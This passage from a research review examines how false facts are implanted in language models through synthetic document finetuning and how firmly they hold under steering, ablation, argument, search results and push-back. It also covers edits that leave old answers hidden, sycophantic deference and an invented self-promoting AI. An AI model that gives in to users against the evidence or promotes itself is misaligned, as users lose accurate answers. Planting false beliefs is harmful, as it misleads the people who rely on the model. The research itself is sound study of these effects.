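They computed a separate average at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens of web text unrelated to the implanted facts. If finetuning had changed only how the model represents cake temperatures, we would expect very little of interest in these averages.

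Minder and colleagues then added a multiple of δ to every token while the finetuned model answered 20 everyday prompts, using the highest strength that kept the text coherent. They tested five false facts in each of four models, 20 SDF models in all, and found that steering made the output closely resemble the training documents. For example, when asked for a two-sentence joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a small Gemma model trained on the false cake facts began its reply with "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method".

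The effect is strong, but it seems to reflect the topic of the documents more than the truth of the claim. The team gave an AI agent the steered text, along with words that the direction revealed, and asked it to work out what each model's finetuning was about. They graded its guesses from 1 to 5. For SDF models, a 2 required the general topic and higher grades required specific facts. In the cake example, the agent described technical cookery instruction that emphasized scientific terms, and scored a 3. Across 33 finetuned models, including some with other kinds of training, it scored at least a 2 in 91% of cases and at least a 4 in only 30%.

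Documents that taught true facts about baking would presumably leave much the same trace. Adding δ makes a model bring up baking, whereas adding a belief direction should make it more willing to accept a claim on any subject, so the two could affect the answer "450°F" quite differently.

Minder and colleagues also steered models that already held the implanted fact, so their experiment cannot show whether δ is enough to produce it. To test that, one would add δ to the original model and ask it about oven temperatures.

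Yang and Jia had a milder version of this problem with narrow data. Besides their belief direction, they built one from the answers that Llama itself had retracted on a single dataset. Steering along it produced retractions, but about 57% of them awkwardly turned the model's answer into a possessive, as in "Hillary Clinton's friend". About 18% of the retractions used to build the direction had that form, compared with 1% of the answers the model had not retracted, so the direction captured the phrasing as well as the behaviour.

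### Removing that change

The ablation by Minder and colleagues is more delicate than setting a component to zero. They ran both models side by side on the same text. At each token, they replaced the finetuned model's component along δ with the original model's component and left everything else as it was. If v is δ scaled to length 1, the new activation is

h′ = h_finetuned − (v·h_finetuned)v + (v·h_original)v

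For example, suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) and the finetuned activation is (2, 6), which has a component of 6 along v. If the original model's component for that token is 4, the new activation is (0.8, 4.4). This removes the shift along v that finetuning caused and keeps the original model's variation along v.

Researchers removed a direction from three small models and measured how well each one then predicted text. On the synthetic document finetuning (SDF) documents, prediction got worse in all three, so the direction had been helping the models predict the kind of text they had trained on. On ordinary web text, prediction improved in two of the models. It got slightly worse in the third, a Gemma model, but removing control directions worsened it by about as much.

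Minder and colleagues used differences between activations at two random points in ordinary conversations as a stricter control than random vectors. These differences had almost no effect in the other two models.

We would most like to know whether the model still gave 450°F after the ablation, but we can't tell that from a change in prediction error over whole documents. Most of the words in an article about cakes have nothing to do with the temperature. A model could get worse at predicting the article because it no longer expected the subject to be baking, and still give the same oven temperature when asked.

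Indirect evidence suggests that an implanted fact can persist when the direction weakens. When the team mixed enough ordinary text into the training data, the traces in the activations mostly disappeared. The false facts weakened much less in the Qwen and Gemma models, though they weakened noticeably in a small Llama model. Slocum and colleagues mixed in equal amounts of ordinary text for their main experiments, so steering their models along δ might have far less effect than it did in the barista example.

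### Beliefs about the self

One study took the change that finetuning makes in a model and added it to models that had not had that finetuning. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. They wrote about 343 reactions for each of six beliefs that people might hold about themselves: that they are worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the three opposites. Almost none of the reactions named the belief behind them.

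The researchers measured the effect with a questionnaire of 96 situations, each with six replies, one for each belief. They counted the reply with the highest average log-probability per token as the model's choice. The training covered only immediate thoughts, but the models also shifted towards the belief on questions about coping, memory and the causes of events.

Wu and colleagues got a direction for each belief by subtracting the original model's activations from the trained model's on the 12 questions about immediate thoughts. They added 1, 2 or 4 times this difference to the original model's activations at one of three layers, then gave it the rest of the questionnaire. They counted an effect only if the model moved towards the target belief and also chose it more often than chance among beliefs of the same kind (positive or negative), so a direction that only made the model gloomy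 would not count.

The directions passed in 7 of 9 combinations of layer and strength in Llama and in 5 of 9 in each of the other two models. The table shows how many percentage points more often a model chose the belief on questions not used in training.

| Model | Increase after training | Largest increase from adding the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.3 | 13.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 19.4 | 5.8 |
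| Gemma 4 E4B | 17.8 | 7.5 |

Adding a single direction reproduced between 30% and 60% of the training's effect. The rest must depend on something that one fixed vector at one layer can't supply.

Wu and colleagues tested necessity by changing the weights instead of the activations. They split the weight update for each belief into three parts:

ΔW = (part shared by all six beliefs) + (part for positive or negative beliefs) + (part specific to this belief)

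They estimated the parts from two training runs and removed the specific part from a third, to avoid just deleting the quirks of one run. As a control, they removed the specific part of another belief of the same kind. The next table shows how often the models chose the trained belief from among beliefs of the same kind, where chance is 33.3%.

| Model | Full update | Own specific part removed | Another belief's part removed |
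|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1% | 44.8% | 49.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.5% | 43.4% | 49.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 49.8% | 46.5% | 49.6% |

Removing the specific part took away about 35% of the excess over chance in Llama, 41% in Qwen and 20% in Gemma. The control removals took away much less, so each part is somewhat specific to its belief. But most of the trained preference survived, so the models must also have stored it elsewhere.

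This is the most complete set of interventions on a trained-in belief, but the beliefs are very different from the claims in SDF studies. "I am incapable" has no settled truth value for a language model, and no belief dominated the models' choices before training. The training therefore had little to override, which makes these beliefs more like events after a model's training cutoff than like the claim about cakes. The experiments also included no learned belief for comparison. A similar experiment on oven temperatures would have to overcome the model's existing preference for 350°F, so a similar direction might have much less effect.

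### The old answer beneath an edit

None of these experiments measured what happened to the original fact that an implanted one replaced. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) did so for edited models in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*. They use the term "superficial editing" for cases where a model gives the new answer to a plain question but goes back to the old one in certain contexts. In their example, an edit changes the president of the United States from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The edited model completes "The President of the United States is" with "Donald Trump", but if the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes first, it answers "Joe Biden".

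To find out where the old answer came from, Xie and colleagues copied activations from a run with the misleading context into a run without it. Copying the activation at the prompt's last token made the old answer more likely than the new one, but only in the later layers. Something in those layers was evidently adding the old answer to the activation. Switching off a few attention modules in those layers stopped the old answer from overtaking the new one.

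They then converted each attention head's output into word probabilities and picked out the heads that gave the old answer a probability above 10%. They set the output of those heads to zero and ran the misleading prompts again.

| Model | Editing method | Old answer, before and after ablation | New answer, before and after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | ROME | 57.2% → 35.6% | 16.5% → 20.7% |
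| Llama 3 8B | MEMIT | 56.9% → 37.4% | 15.7% → 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ROME | 57.8% → 36.5% | 11.8% → 17.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MEMIT | 57.5% → 32.4% | 12.2% → 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | ROME | 55.7% → 40.0% | 14.0% → 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | MEMIT | 55.0% → 37.3% | 13.8% → 22.2% |

The old answer lost 15.7 to 25.1 percentage points, and the new answer gained in every case. In log-odds, the old answer's lead over the new one shrank by 0.6 to 1.3 but never disappeared. The heads were therefore one source of the old answer, but not the only one.

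Xie and colleagues traced the effect into the heads' weights. They used singular value decomposition, which breaks a weight matrix into the directions it can write to its output. In one head of the edited Llama model, the most important 5% of these directions pointed to the old answer in 63% of cases and to the new one in 2%. Removing the top 10% of directions across the important heads lowered the old answer's probability from 61% to 49%.

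This experiment gives the clearest sign so far that a model can retain old knowledge after an edit changes its answer. It tracks both answers at once, identifies parts of the model that favour the old one, and shows that removing those parts shifts probability towards the new one. Their location makes sense, because ROME and MEMIT rewrite feed-forward weights, which process each token separately, and leave the attention heads unchanged. Any later heads that helped produce "Joe Biden" before the edit could still do so afterwards.

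A simpler explanation may be that the heads just copy names from the prompt. All the misleading contexts mention, repeat or describe the old answer, so a copying head would also write "Joe Biden" to the output, and removing it would also lower that answer's probability. Putting a third name in the context, as in "Is Angela Merkel the President of the U.S.?", would test this. If the same heads then favoured Merkel, they would be copying, but if they still favoured Biden, the old knowledge would be the better explanation.

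The cases were also atypical, because Xie and colleagues chose facts that the original model knew and that edited models had already reverted to under misleading prompts. The ablation helps explain how some edits fail, but it doesn't show that every edit leaves the old answer intact.

The same may not be true of SDF. ROME changes a small, chosen part of the network, but SDF can adjust weights in many layers. Whenever a document gives the oven temperature as 450°F, any trainable part of the model that makes 350°F more likely adds to the prediction error, so training should tend to weaken it. The documents also state the fact in many different contexts, which should leave fewer situations in which the model gives only the old answer. This fits Slocum and colleagues' finding that SDF implants facts much more deeply than AlphaEdit does.

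However, training only has to make 450°F the more likely answer, which it can do without erasing 350°F. Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern in small Llama models after unlearning, which is meant to make a model forget something. Removing the top 10% of directions from the important heads cut the probability of the supposedly forgotten answer from 54% to 29%. Unlearning usually relies on further training rather than on rewriting selected weights, so old answers may well survive ordinary training too. The direct test for SDF would be to remove any attention heads that still favour 350°F in a cake model and see whether the model becomes more confident of 450°F.

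## Do implanted facts give way more easily to prompts, argument or longer reasoning?

Researchers can also test an implanted fact without changing the model's activations, by warning the model, arguing with it or making it think for longer. Facts implanted by SDF mostly survive these tests, although egregious ones often don't. It is much less clear that implanted facts give way more easily than learned facts would, because the main experiments challenged models only on false facts, and models also abandon many correct answers when a user objects.

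### Warnings, criticism and debate

Slocum and colleagues first asked open-ended questions about each implanted fact, such as whether Kansas voters had passed or defeated a 2022 amendment to remove abortion rights from the state constitution. Voters defeated it, but in the implanted story it passed by 52% to 48%. As in the tests of generality, a judge model graded the answers. The researchers then repeated the questions under three kinds of pressure.

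The first was the system prompt from their probe test, which warned the model that its finetuning had included something false. This lowered belief in SDF facts only slightly, but lowered belief in prompted facts a lot. In the Kansas example, the SDF model repeated the implanted result, including the vote shares, while the prompted model and a model edited with AlphaEdit correctly said that voters had defeated the amendment. Edited facts did badly throughout these tests, partly because many had never been properly implanted.

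The warning is a harsher test of a prompted fact than of an SDF fact, because a prompted model can obey it just by ignoring the earlier instruction to assert the claim. The result is therefore good evidence that SDF does more than make a model comply, but it doesn't measure how firmly the model holds the fact.

Slocum and colleagues also made the warning more specific in steps. They first told the models only to scrutinise their knowledge, then added that some of their recent answers had supported a false belief, and finally that finetuning had implanted that belief. Each addition lowered belief slightly in SDF models and much more in prompted ones. The researchers also explained SDF to some models by putting a blog post about it in the system prompt, and to others by training them on 40,000 paraphrases of the post before implanting the fact. Neither method changed how much the models believed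 the implanted facts.

For the second kind of pressure, the researchers showed the model an answer that fitted the implanted fact, told it that a different model with some false beliefs had written the answer, and asked what was false. SDF models usually missed the falsehood unless the fact was among the least plausible. The Kansas model found fault only with a detail about whether the courts were still blocking a six-week abortion ban, then repeated that the amendment had passed. The prompted model identified the error and added that 59% had voted against the amendment.

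The model that had learned the inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified the law as false when asked to critique a text that stated it. The model had evidently retained the inverse square law in some form and could still use it when looking for a mistake. Xie and colleagues similarly found that the old answers to edited facts came back only in certain contexts.

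However, the request implies that the text contains a mistake. A model that has to find one may pick the most surprising claim, even if it had accepted that claim earlier. One useful control would be to give the cubic-gravity model a text that states the inverse square law, which it should object to if it really believes the inverse cube law. Another would be to give an unedited model a correct physics text and tell it that the writer had false beliefs. If it often "found" errors, then flagging the cube law would be weaker evidence of disbelief.

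The third test was a four-turn debate in which Claude 4 Sonnet tried to persuade the model that the implanted fact was false by pointing out contradictions it led to. SDF models mostly kept their facts and often argued back with details from the universe context, while prompted models often gave up. As in the other tests, SDF was weakest on egregious facts.

The debates may have been easier to withstand than they sound. In the Kansas debate that Slocum and colleagues published, Claude argued that a four-point margin was too narrow for a six-week ban to take effect at once. It never told the SDF model that the amendment had failed. This is a poor argument. An amendment that passes narrowly has still passed, so someone who sincerely remembered it passing would have had no reason to change their mind.

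Such debates are also hard to score. The SDF model praised its opponent's "meticulous analysis" but conceded nothing. The prompted model apologised and called its own account problematic, but never said that the amendment had failed. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, found that apologies accompany maintained claims as often as revised ones. A judge therefore has to check whether the model still maintains its claim, regardless of its tone.

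The judge used by Slocum and colleagues did this, but they discarded any answer it found ambiguous. If pressure made a model's answers vaguer, more of them would be discarded, and the share of remaining answers supporting the false fact could stay high. Knowing how many answers they discarded with and without pressure would help to check this.

### What wears an SDF fact down

Several other kinds of pressure had little effect. The SDF models still gave the implanted answer when the researchers surrounded the question with up to ten unrelated and provocative distractions, which can undo shallow finetuning. When the researchers presented outside facts that contradicted the implanted one, the models usually reconciled the two, often with a vague remark about the need for nuance.

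The researchers also tested the implanted fact against the model's training to avoid harm by describing situations in which acting on the false fact would hurt someone. For comparison, they told an unedited model to pretend that the fact was true. This model went along with the fact in ordinary questions, but in the harmful situations it asserted subtle and before-cutoff facts much less often than the SDF models did. This suggests that SDF models aren't just pretending.

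Showing the model a full alternative account worked much better than arguing. When the researchers presented the true and false universe contexts together and asked which was more likely to be true, SDF models mostly rejected the egregious facts. Belief in these facts also fell significantly when the researchers added a system prompt asserting them. Perhaps spelling out the claim helped the models notice how implausible it was.

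Apparent search results substantially lowered belief in the implanted facts, more than any other form of pressure did. The researchers put the model in a made-up agent setting and wrote the start of its response so that it appeared to have searched the web and found the true universe context. The same text had less effect when a user supplied it, although a confident, authoritative tone increased the effect. It had the least effect in a system prompt.

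### Push-back against facts in a prompt tag

Prompt-conditioned SDF, which trains one model to believe whatever fact appears in a prompt tag, produces beliefs that are easier to dislodge than those from ordinary SDF. Sutradhar and Roger compared it with 25 ordinary SDF models, each trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

They first asked questions that presupposed the truth. With a tag stating that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, they asked for the best ferry routes for seeing its skyline, so the model had to contradict the question to keep the fact. In other questions, they stated the truth and asked the model to reconcile it with the false fact. For example, they told a model that business registries placed Microsoft's earliest office in Albuquerque in 1975, when its tag said that the company was founded in Seattle in 1978. The model explained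 that Albuquerque was just an early operating site. Ordinary SDF models did better on these questions in every plausibility class.

In the push-back test, the user asked what the model knew about the claim and whether it was accurate. The user then asked whether the model was sure, since reliable sources disagreed, and finally said that authoritative references clearly stated the opposite. The model passed only if it asserted the fact at both the start and the end of the conversation. On a set of 80 false facts, Qwen3-8B passed in 0.6% of conversations before any training, 47% after prompt-conditioned SDF and 55% after the further reinforcement learning. Ordinary SDF models again did better in the main comparison.

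A model can fail either by never asserting the fact or by asserting it and then giving in, and these rates count both as failures. A pass rate of 47% could mean that the model asserted 90% of the facts and held to about half of them, or that it asserted 60% and held to nearly four-fifths. The original model's 0.6% pass rate probably reflects very little giving in, because it would usually reject an obviously false claim when first asked whether the claim was accurate.

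The weak points were egregious facts and, more surprisingly, facts from after the training cutoff. Post-cutoff facts are among the easiest to implant by ordinary SDF, since the model has no memory that contradicts them. But when such a fact appears only in a tag, the model also has no memory that supports it. Sutradhar and Roger found in their other tests that the model tends to attribute such a fact to the prompt.

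### More time to think

If an implanted fact conflicts with much of what a model knows, we might expect the model to notice when it has time to think. Slocum and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers. They implanted six facts, two from each of the egregious, subtle and before-cutoff classes, including the cake and Kansas facts. They then lengthened the model's reasoning in four ways:

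- asking for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps of thought
- asking for increasingly deep and rigorous analysis
- telling the model to think aloud for anything from five seconds to a full working day
- forcing an exact number of reasoning tokens, by cutting off long reasoning and blocking the token that would end short reasoning

In every case, the researchers also told the model to consider how reliable its knowledge was and whether it contradicted other things it knew. None of the four methods consistently reduced belief, either overall or within any plausibility class. The researchers stopped at about 1,200 tokens, or roughly two pages of text, because the model only repeated itself after that.

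While reasoning, the model switched between the false account and the true one in at most 10% of cases. When it switched, it usually moved towards the truth on egregious facts but towards the implanted version on more plausible ones. In one example about cakes, the model recalled the common advice to bake at 350°F, weighed it against the implanted 450°F and settled on 450°F.

Slocum and colleagues offer two explanations. SDF beliefs may be robust enough to survive reflection, or models may not have learned to use reasoning to question their beliefs, because their training rewards reasoning that solves problems. If the second explanation is right, developers could train future models to examine their own beliefs better, but this skill might be too specialised for ordinary training to encourage.

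The second explanation is more plausible if a model's answer is often settled before its reasoning begins. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested this on five small chat models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. They used four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence mentioning both Iwo Jima and an iPhone contains an anachronism. For each kind, they trained a probe to predict the model's eventual answer from activations at the last token before the reasoning began. Guessing would again score 0.5.

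They also took 50 correct answers per model and task and altered the reasoning in two ways. In one version, they replaced it with an ellipsis, and in the other, they made small changes so that it implied the opposite answer. The table gives the range across the five models.

| Task | Probe score before reasoning | Answers changed, reasoning removed | Answers changed, wrong reasoning inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
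| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Acceptable social behaviour | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Plausible sports claims | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

On the first two tasks, the probe could predict the answer almost perfectly before the model wrote any reasoning, and deleting the reasoning rarely changed the answer. Prediction was hardest for logical deduction, where reasoning made most of the models considerably more accurate. Recalling a fact such as an oven temperature seems more like spotting an anachronism, such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima, than like logical deduction.

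Cox and colleagues also steered the models along the probe's direction while they reasoned. This flipped answers more often than steering in random orthogonal directions, and the models sometimes invented support for the new answer. One model, steered to accept a sports claim about Lionel Messi, stated that he was a basketball player. The steering continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have partly changed the answer directly rather than through an earlier commitment. Still, the invented support shows that a model can reason fluently towards a conclusion that steering produced.

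If Qwen3-32B works like this, asking it to think longer about cakes mostly produces more text supporting 450°F. A learned fact would survive for the same reason, so we would learn little about how deeply the model holds either fact by making it reason for longer. Inserting contrary reasoning would be a stronger test. Models needed no reasoning to spot anachronisms, yet misleading reasoning overturned more than half of their correct answers. Researchers could insert reasoning that leads to 350°F into the model with the implanted fact and reasoning that leads to 450°F into the original model, then compare how often each changes its answer.

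There is good reason to doubt that Qwen3-32B works like this, however. Cox and colleagues repeated their experiments on one model trained to reason, GPT-OSS 20B. The probe did considerably worse on every task except anachronisms, and steering changed hardly any more answers than a random direction did, even on anachronisms. They suspect that such models make more of the decision while reasoning. Qwen3-32B is also a reasoning model, so it may have had a real chance to reconsider as it reasoned. Cox and colleagues tested only one reasoning model, so we can't say which description fits Qwen3-32B better.

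### Do learned facts hold up any better?

Slocum and colleagues compared their three ways of implanting facts. They report no test of whether an unedited model keeps asserting a true fact under the same system prompt, request for criticism or debate. Sutradhar and Roger report no such test for push-back either. We therefore know that SDF facts hold up better than prompted ones, and that egregious SDF facts hold up worse than plausible ones, but not how any of them compare with learned facts.

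The search-results experiment comes closest to a matched comparison, because Slocum and colleagues also ran it in reverse. They gave an unedited model search results containing the false universe context, which contradicted what it had learned. For most classes of fact, the model adopted the false account about as often as SDF models returned to the true one. The researchers concluded that authoritative text strongly affects models in either direction, and that this explains why the SDF facts gave way.

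On this test, implanted facts were about as easy to overturn as the learned facts they had replaced. This is somewhat surprising. The SDF models had learned the true version in pretraining and might still have had traces of it, which should have made the implanted facts easier to overturn, while the false version was new to the unedited model. But several paragraphs of apparent search results are very strong pressure. If they overturned most facts of both kinds, they could have hidden a real difference in firmness, much as very strong steering can make different facts look alike. Weaker evidence, such as a single sentence, might reveal a difference.

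A matched debate would be harder to arrange. An opponent of the implanted inverse cube law can point to real contradictions, such as the observed orbits of the planets, while an opponent of the learned inverse square law has to invent them. A learned fact might therefore survive a debate because the arguments against it were worse, even if the model held it no more firmly than an implanted one. Implanted true facts would be a useful comparison, since they would be as hard to argue against as learned facts.

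*Room to Reconsider* (2026) gives some idea of how often models abandon correct answers. After a model answered a multiple-choice question, the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model then wrote a reply of limited length and chose again. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, Qwen3-4B abandoned 12.4% of its correct answers when it finished its reply and 38.7% when the limit cut it off.

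Some of this gap may arise because harder questions led to longer replies. But the gap is large enough to distort a comparison if, say, the implanted facts led to longer replies than the learned ones. To avoid this, researchers would need either to let the model finish its replies or to compare facts with replies of similar length.

Another study, *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), tested three ways for a user to question an answer. DeepSeek kept 57%, 61% or 69% of its correct answers, depending on the method. A GPT model was steadier in the only comparable result, changing 10% to 14% of its initially correct responses to wrong ones on questions that had no answer.

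These figures can't be subtracted from the results for implanted facts, because the models, questions and objections all differed. But they show that it is normal for models to abandon true answers under push-back. The prompt-conditioned model fails to hold about half of its tagged facts, and some of those failures are probably of a kind it would also show on true facts.

The usual way of scoring belief overlooks the possibility that implanted facts are more robust than learned ones. Slocum and colleagues treat greater robustness as a sign of deeper belief. But if a model abandons a third of its true answers when a user objects and hardly any of its implanted ones, the implanted facts don't behave like learned facts. Thousands of documents may have trained the model to defend them.

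### Weak belief or deference?

A model may drop an answer because it was never very sure of it, or because it tends to go along with the user whatever it believes. We learn something about the fact only in the first case. In *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models* (2026), greater confidence generally made models more resistant to pressure. But when a group aggressively insisted on another answer, Qwen2.5 went along more than 60% of the time even at nearly the highest level of confidence. So if an implanted fact gave way under such pressure, we couldn't conclude that the model had barely believed it.

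*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) measures these influences separately by planting a correct or incorrect verdict in the conversation as if the model had given it. The user then argues for one side or the other, or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. Deference is how much the second verdict follows the user's side, whichever verdict was planted. Capitulation is how much more often the model abandons the planted verdict when the user opposes it than after the neutral remark.

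The neutral remark matters because models also change their answers without pressure. An OLMo-3 7B checkpoint from the end of the first stage of pretraining abandoned the planted verdict 46% of the time after a neutral remark. A finished chat model is probably much steadier, but correcting for such changes could still affect how we read a test of implanted facts.

Suppose a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F abandons that claim in 40% of conversations after an objection and 30% after a neutral remark. The original model abandons 350°F in 20% after an objection and 10% after a neutral remark. The objection adds 10 percentage points in both cases, and in log-odds it has a larger effect on the learned fact (0.8 against 0.4). The implanted fact would therefore be less stable in general but no more sensitive to pressure. Comparing only the rates after an objection would make it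 look twice as fragile under pressure.

Apparent deference may also be a reasonable response to information, since a user who says "that's wrong" might know something. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tested this by telling models who would see their answers. A user's false claim pulled models towards the wrong answer by a similar amount whether the user or only a private grader would see it. When the user's claim conflicted with another source, models that changed their answers tended to follow whichever source the prompt presented as more trustworthy, often by a large margin.

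This suggests that models treat a user's objection largely as evidence, although a habit of agreeing with users could persist even when the user isn't looking. This interpretation also fits the results for SDF facts, which mostly survived an opponent's arguments but gave way to apparent search results. An SDF model may give more weight to search results than to an opponent's word.

*BeliefScope* (2026) separates the effects of new evidence and social pressure by adding or withholding each independently for the same question. It warns that an average effect of evidence close to zero can hide large movements in opposite directions on different groups of questions. It also warns that a model may cite the evidence to justify its new answer even when something else helped to change it. The debates about implanted facts mixed evidence and pressure in every turn, so we can't tell which of them led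 some models to change their answers.

A simple variation could test whether a model gives up an implanted fact only out of deference to the user. After the cake model answers 450°F, the user could insist on the correct 350°F in some conversations and on 475°F in others. If the model were only deferring, it should accept either figure about equally often. If it accepted 350°F much more readily, its original knowledge was probably contributing. Running the same test on the original model, with the user insisting on 450°F or another wrong temperature, would show how often it gives up a learned fact out of deference alone.

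But finetuning can change how readily a model defers, so the original model may no longer be a fair baseline. Wu and colleagues trained models to hold positive or negative beliefs about themselves, without teaching them new facts about the test questions, and found that this could change how they responded to push-back. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer 19 to 23 percentage points more often when trained to regard itself as worthless than when trained to regard itself as worthy. In Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, the difference was only about one point. A finetuned model that gives up an implanted fact may therefore have become more willing to give up any answer, so the same test should also challenge some of its learned facts.

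## What besides weaker belief could make implanted facts respond differently?

Along with the target belief, finetuning can change the model's willingness to defer, distort the direction that researchers use to measure belief, make the implanted topic unusually prominent, and leave traces of the documents' wording. The amount and kind of training also matter. Any of these could make an implanted fact respond differently from a learned one that the model believes equally strongly, and some could hide a real difference.

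### When invented things start to look real

Reality drift is the most striking of these side effects. Nutter and colleagues trained chat models on about 40,000 documents describing PRISM-4, an AI system from an invented company called Nexus Research, and its supposed habits, such as promoting itself or protecting animals. The models came to treat PRISM-4 and Nexus Research as real, as intended, but they also began to treat other invented things as real. Qwen3-14B's estimate of the chance that Harry Potter is real rose from 1% before training to 55% after.

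These percentages come from questions like "Is Harry Potter real or imaginary? It is". The researchers compared the model's probabilities for the two possible next words and averaged over seven wordings and several system prompts. They tested 50 real things, 49 well-known fictional ones and 47 they had made up, such as Orrenhaus Labs.

The Harry Potter figure probably overstates the problem. In four of the seven wordings, the two words together typically had less than 5% of the original Qwen model's probability, so the comparison left out most of what the model might have written. When the trained Qwen models could answer freely, they treated fictional things as real in 30% of the answers that took a position, compared with 53% by the word probabilities. For made-up things, the two methods nearly agreed, at 58% and 60%. A fact's margin has the same weakness if it compares two answers that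 the model would rarely give.

Nutter and colleagues also trained a probe on the original model's activations for unrelated statements, such as ones about cities, and applied it unchanged to statements like "Orrenhaus Labs exists in the real world". In Qwen, SDF shrank the gap between the average readings for real and made-up things from 30.0 to 9.7 percentage points. Most of the change came from the real things, which the SDF documents never mentioned. Their average fell from 76% to 60%, while the average for made-up things rose only from 45% to 50%.

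After finetuning, the probe's readings moved closer together but mostly kept their order. In the original Qwen model, the probe ranked ordinary true statements above false ones perfectly, and it still scored about 0.98 after training. Under other prompts, its score fell from about 0.97 to between 0.87 and 0.90. In Llama 3.3 70B, it ranked real things above fictional and made-up ones almost as well as before (0.82, down from 0.84), even though the gap between its readings for real and made-up things shrank from 28.6 to 11.1 points. A fixed cut-off between "true" and "false" could therefore give different results after finetuning, even if the ranking stayed the same.

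Refitting the direction in the finetuned model helps if the old direction has only rotated, but not if training has mixed true and false statements together so that no single direction separates them as cleanly as before. Small tests on Llama 3 models suggest that training on false facts can reduce separation in this way, and refitting the probe did not restore it. Training on maths problems also caused some loss of separation, so part of the effect may come from a change of subject rather than from falsehood. Researchers could check this by training another copy of the model on the same number of documents about true facts and measuring how much separation it loses.

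Reality drift needs its own control, because a model that has become more credulous in general will also accept an implanted claim more readily. Researchers can measure the drift with similar falsehoods that appear in none of the SDF documents. Suppose SDF raises the log-odds of the 450°F claim by 6 and of an untrained falsehood about bread by 1.5. Then only about 4.5 of the increase is specific to the implanted claim.

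### Adding the documents before chat training

Nutter and colleagues suspected that SDF causes this damage by interfering with the model's assistant training. Their alternative, grafting, keeps the two apart. They train on the documents using the base model, as it was before assistant training, and record how much each weight changes. They then add those changes to the finished chat model:

grafted weights = chat weights + (base weights after SDF − base weights)

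Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model and 0.58 in the chat model, and SDF moves the base model's weight to 0.53. Grafting adds this change of 0.03 to the chat model's weight, giving 0.61. Ordinary SDF would start from 0.58 and could move the weight up or down, whichever helped to predict the documents, even if this undid some of the assistant training.

The next table gives averages over models with four different habits. "Target belief" is the probability the models assign to PRISM-4 and Nexus Research being real. The next two columns show how much higher this probability is for real things than for made-up or fictional ones, and the last gives the probe's gap between real and made-up things.

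| Model | Version | Target belief | Real minus made-up | Real minus fictional | Probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Original | 25.1 | 87.4 | 84.8 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | Ordinary SDF | 95.1 | 31.4 | 38.6 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | Grafted | 98.1 | 69.7 | 63.0 | 18.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Original | 38.5 | 78.0 | 86.5 | 28.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Ordinary SDF | 94.8 | 22.6 | 50.3 | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Grafted | 97.8 | 66.1 | 81.2 | 20.7 |

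Grafting produced the target belief at least as strongly as ordinary SDF and avoided most of the drift. But these documents were full of invented names, which may have encouraged the models to accept other invented names. Ordinary SDF did less damage in an experiment with false facts, such as Ed Sheeran winning the Olympic 100 metres, which is closer to the implanted facts in this report. It lowered Qwen's gap between real and made-up things from 87.3 to 67.4.

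That experiment also compared the two methods at nearly equal strengths of belief, by stopping ordinary SDF once it had implanted the facts about as firmly as grafting did. Belief was then 84 for ordinary SDF and 82 for grafting. The gap between real and made-up things was 60.3 for ordinary SDF and 80.5 for grafting. The average score on tests of knowledge, instruction-following and tool use was 66.3 for ordinary SDF and 78.1 for grafting, compared with 78.9 for the original model. Two models can therefore hold an implanted fact about equally firmly and still differ greatly on other measures.

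Grafting only approximates adding the documents before assistant training. To test how closely, Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen's base model on a mixture of documents about PRISM-4 and ordinary educational text, then gave it 200,000 examples of assistant training. This model believed in PRISM-4 as strongly as the grafted and ordinary SDF models did, but it believed in made-up things only 5 points more than a control model trained without the documents. In this comparison, grafting avoided only about a third of the drift that ordinary SDF caused. Commercial models get far more assistant training, so the result may not fully apply to them.

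In the same experiment, the ordinary SDF model scored only 3% on a set of school maths problems, compared with 65% for the grafted model and 82% for the control. Lower learning rates prevented much of this loss of ability but weakened the trained habit. In tests of longer reasoning, an implanted fact might survive because the damaged model could no longer work out what contradicted it, so researchers should check the model's general reasoning before they interpret such a result.

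Grafting helps much more when the weight changes are learned after assistant training has begun. Nutter and colleagues ran SDF on versions of OLMo-3-32B from several points in its training, then added the resulting weight changes to the finished model. Changes learned before assistant training lowered the gap between real and made-up things only from 72.1 to 69.5, while changes learned at any later stage lowered it to between 41.8 and 48.7.

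Testing only behaviour might also make grafted models' belief look weaker than it is. Grafted Llama models showed their trained habits much less than ordinary SDF models did (42.5 against 74.6 out of 100), although their belief in PRISM-4 was slightly stronger.

### A topic that keeps coming up

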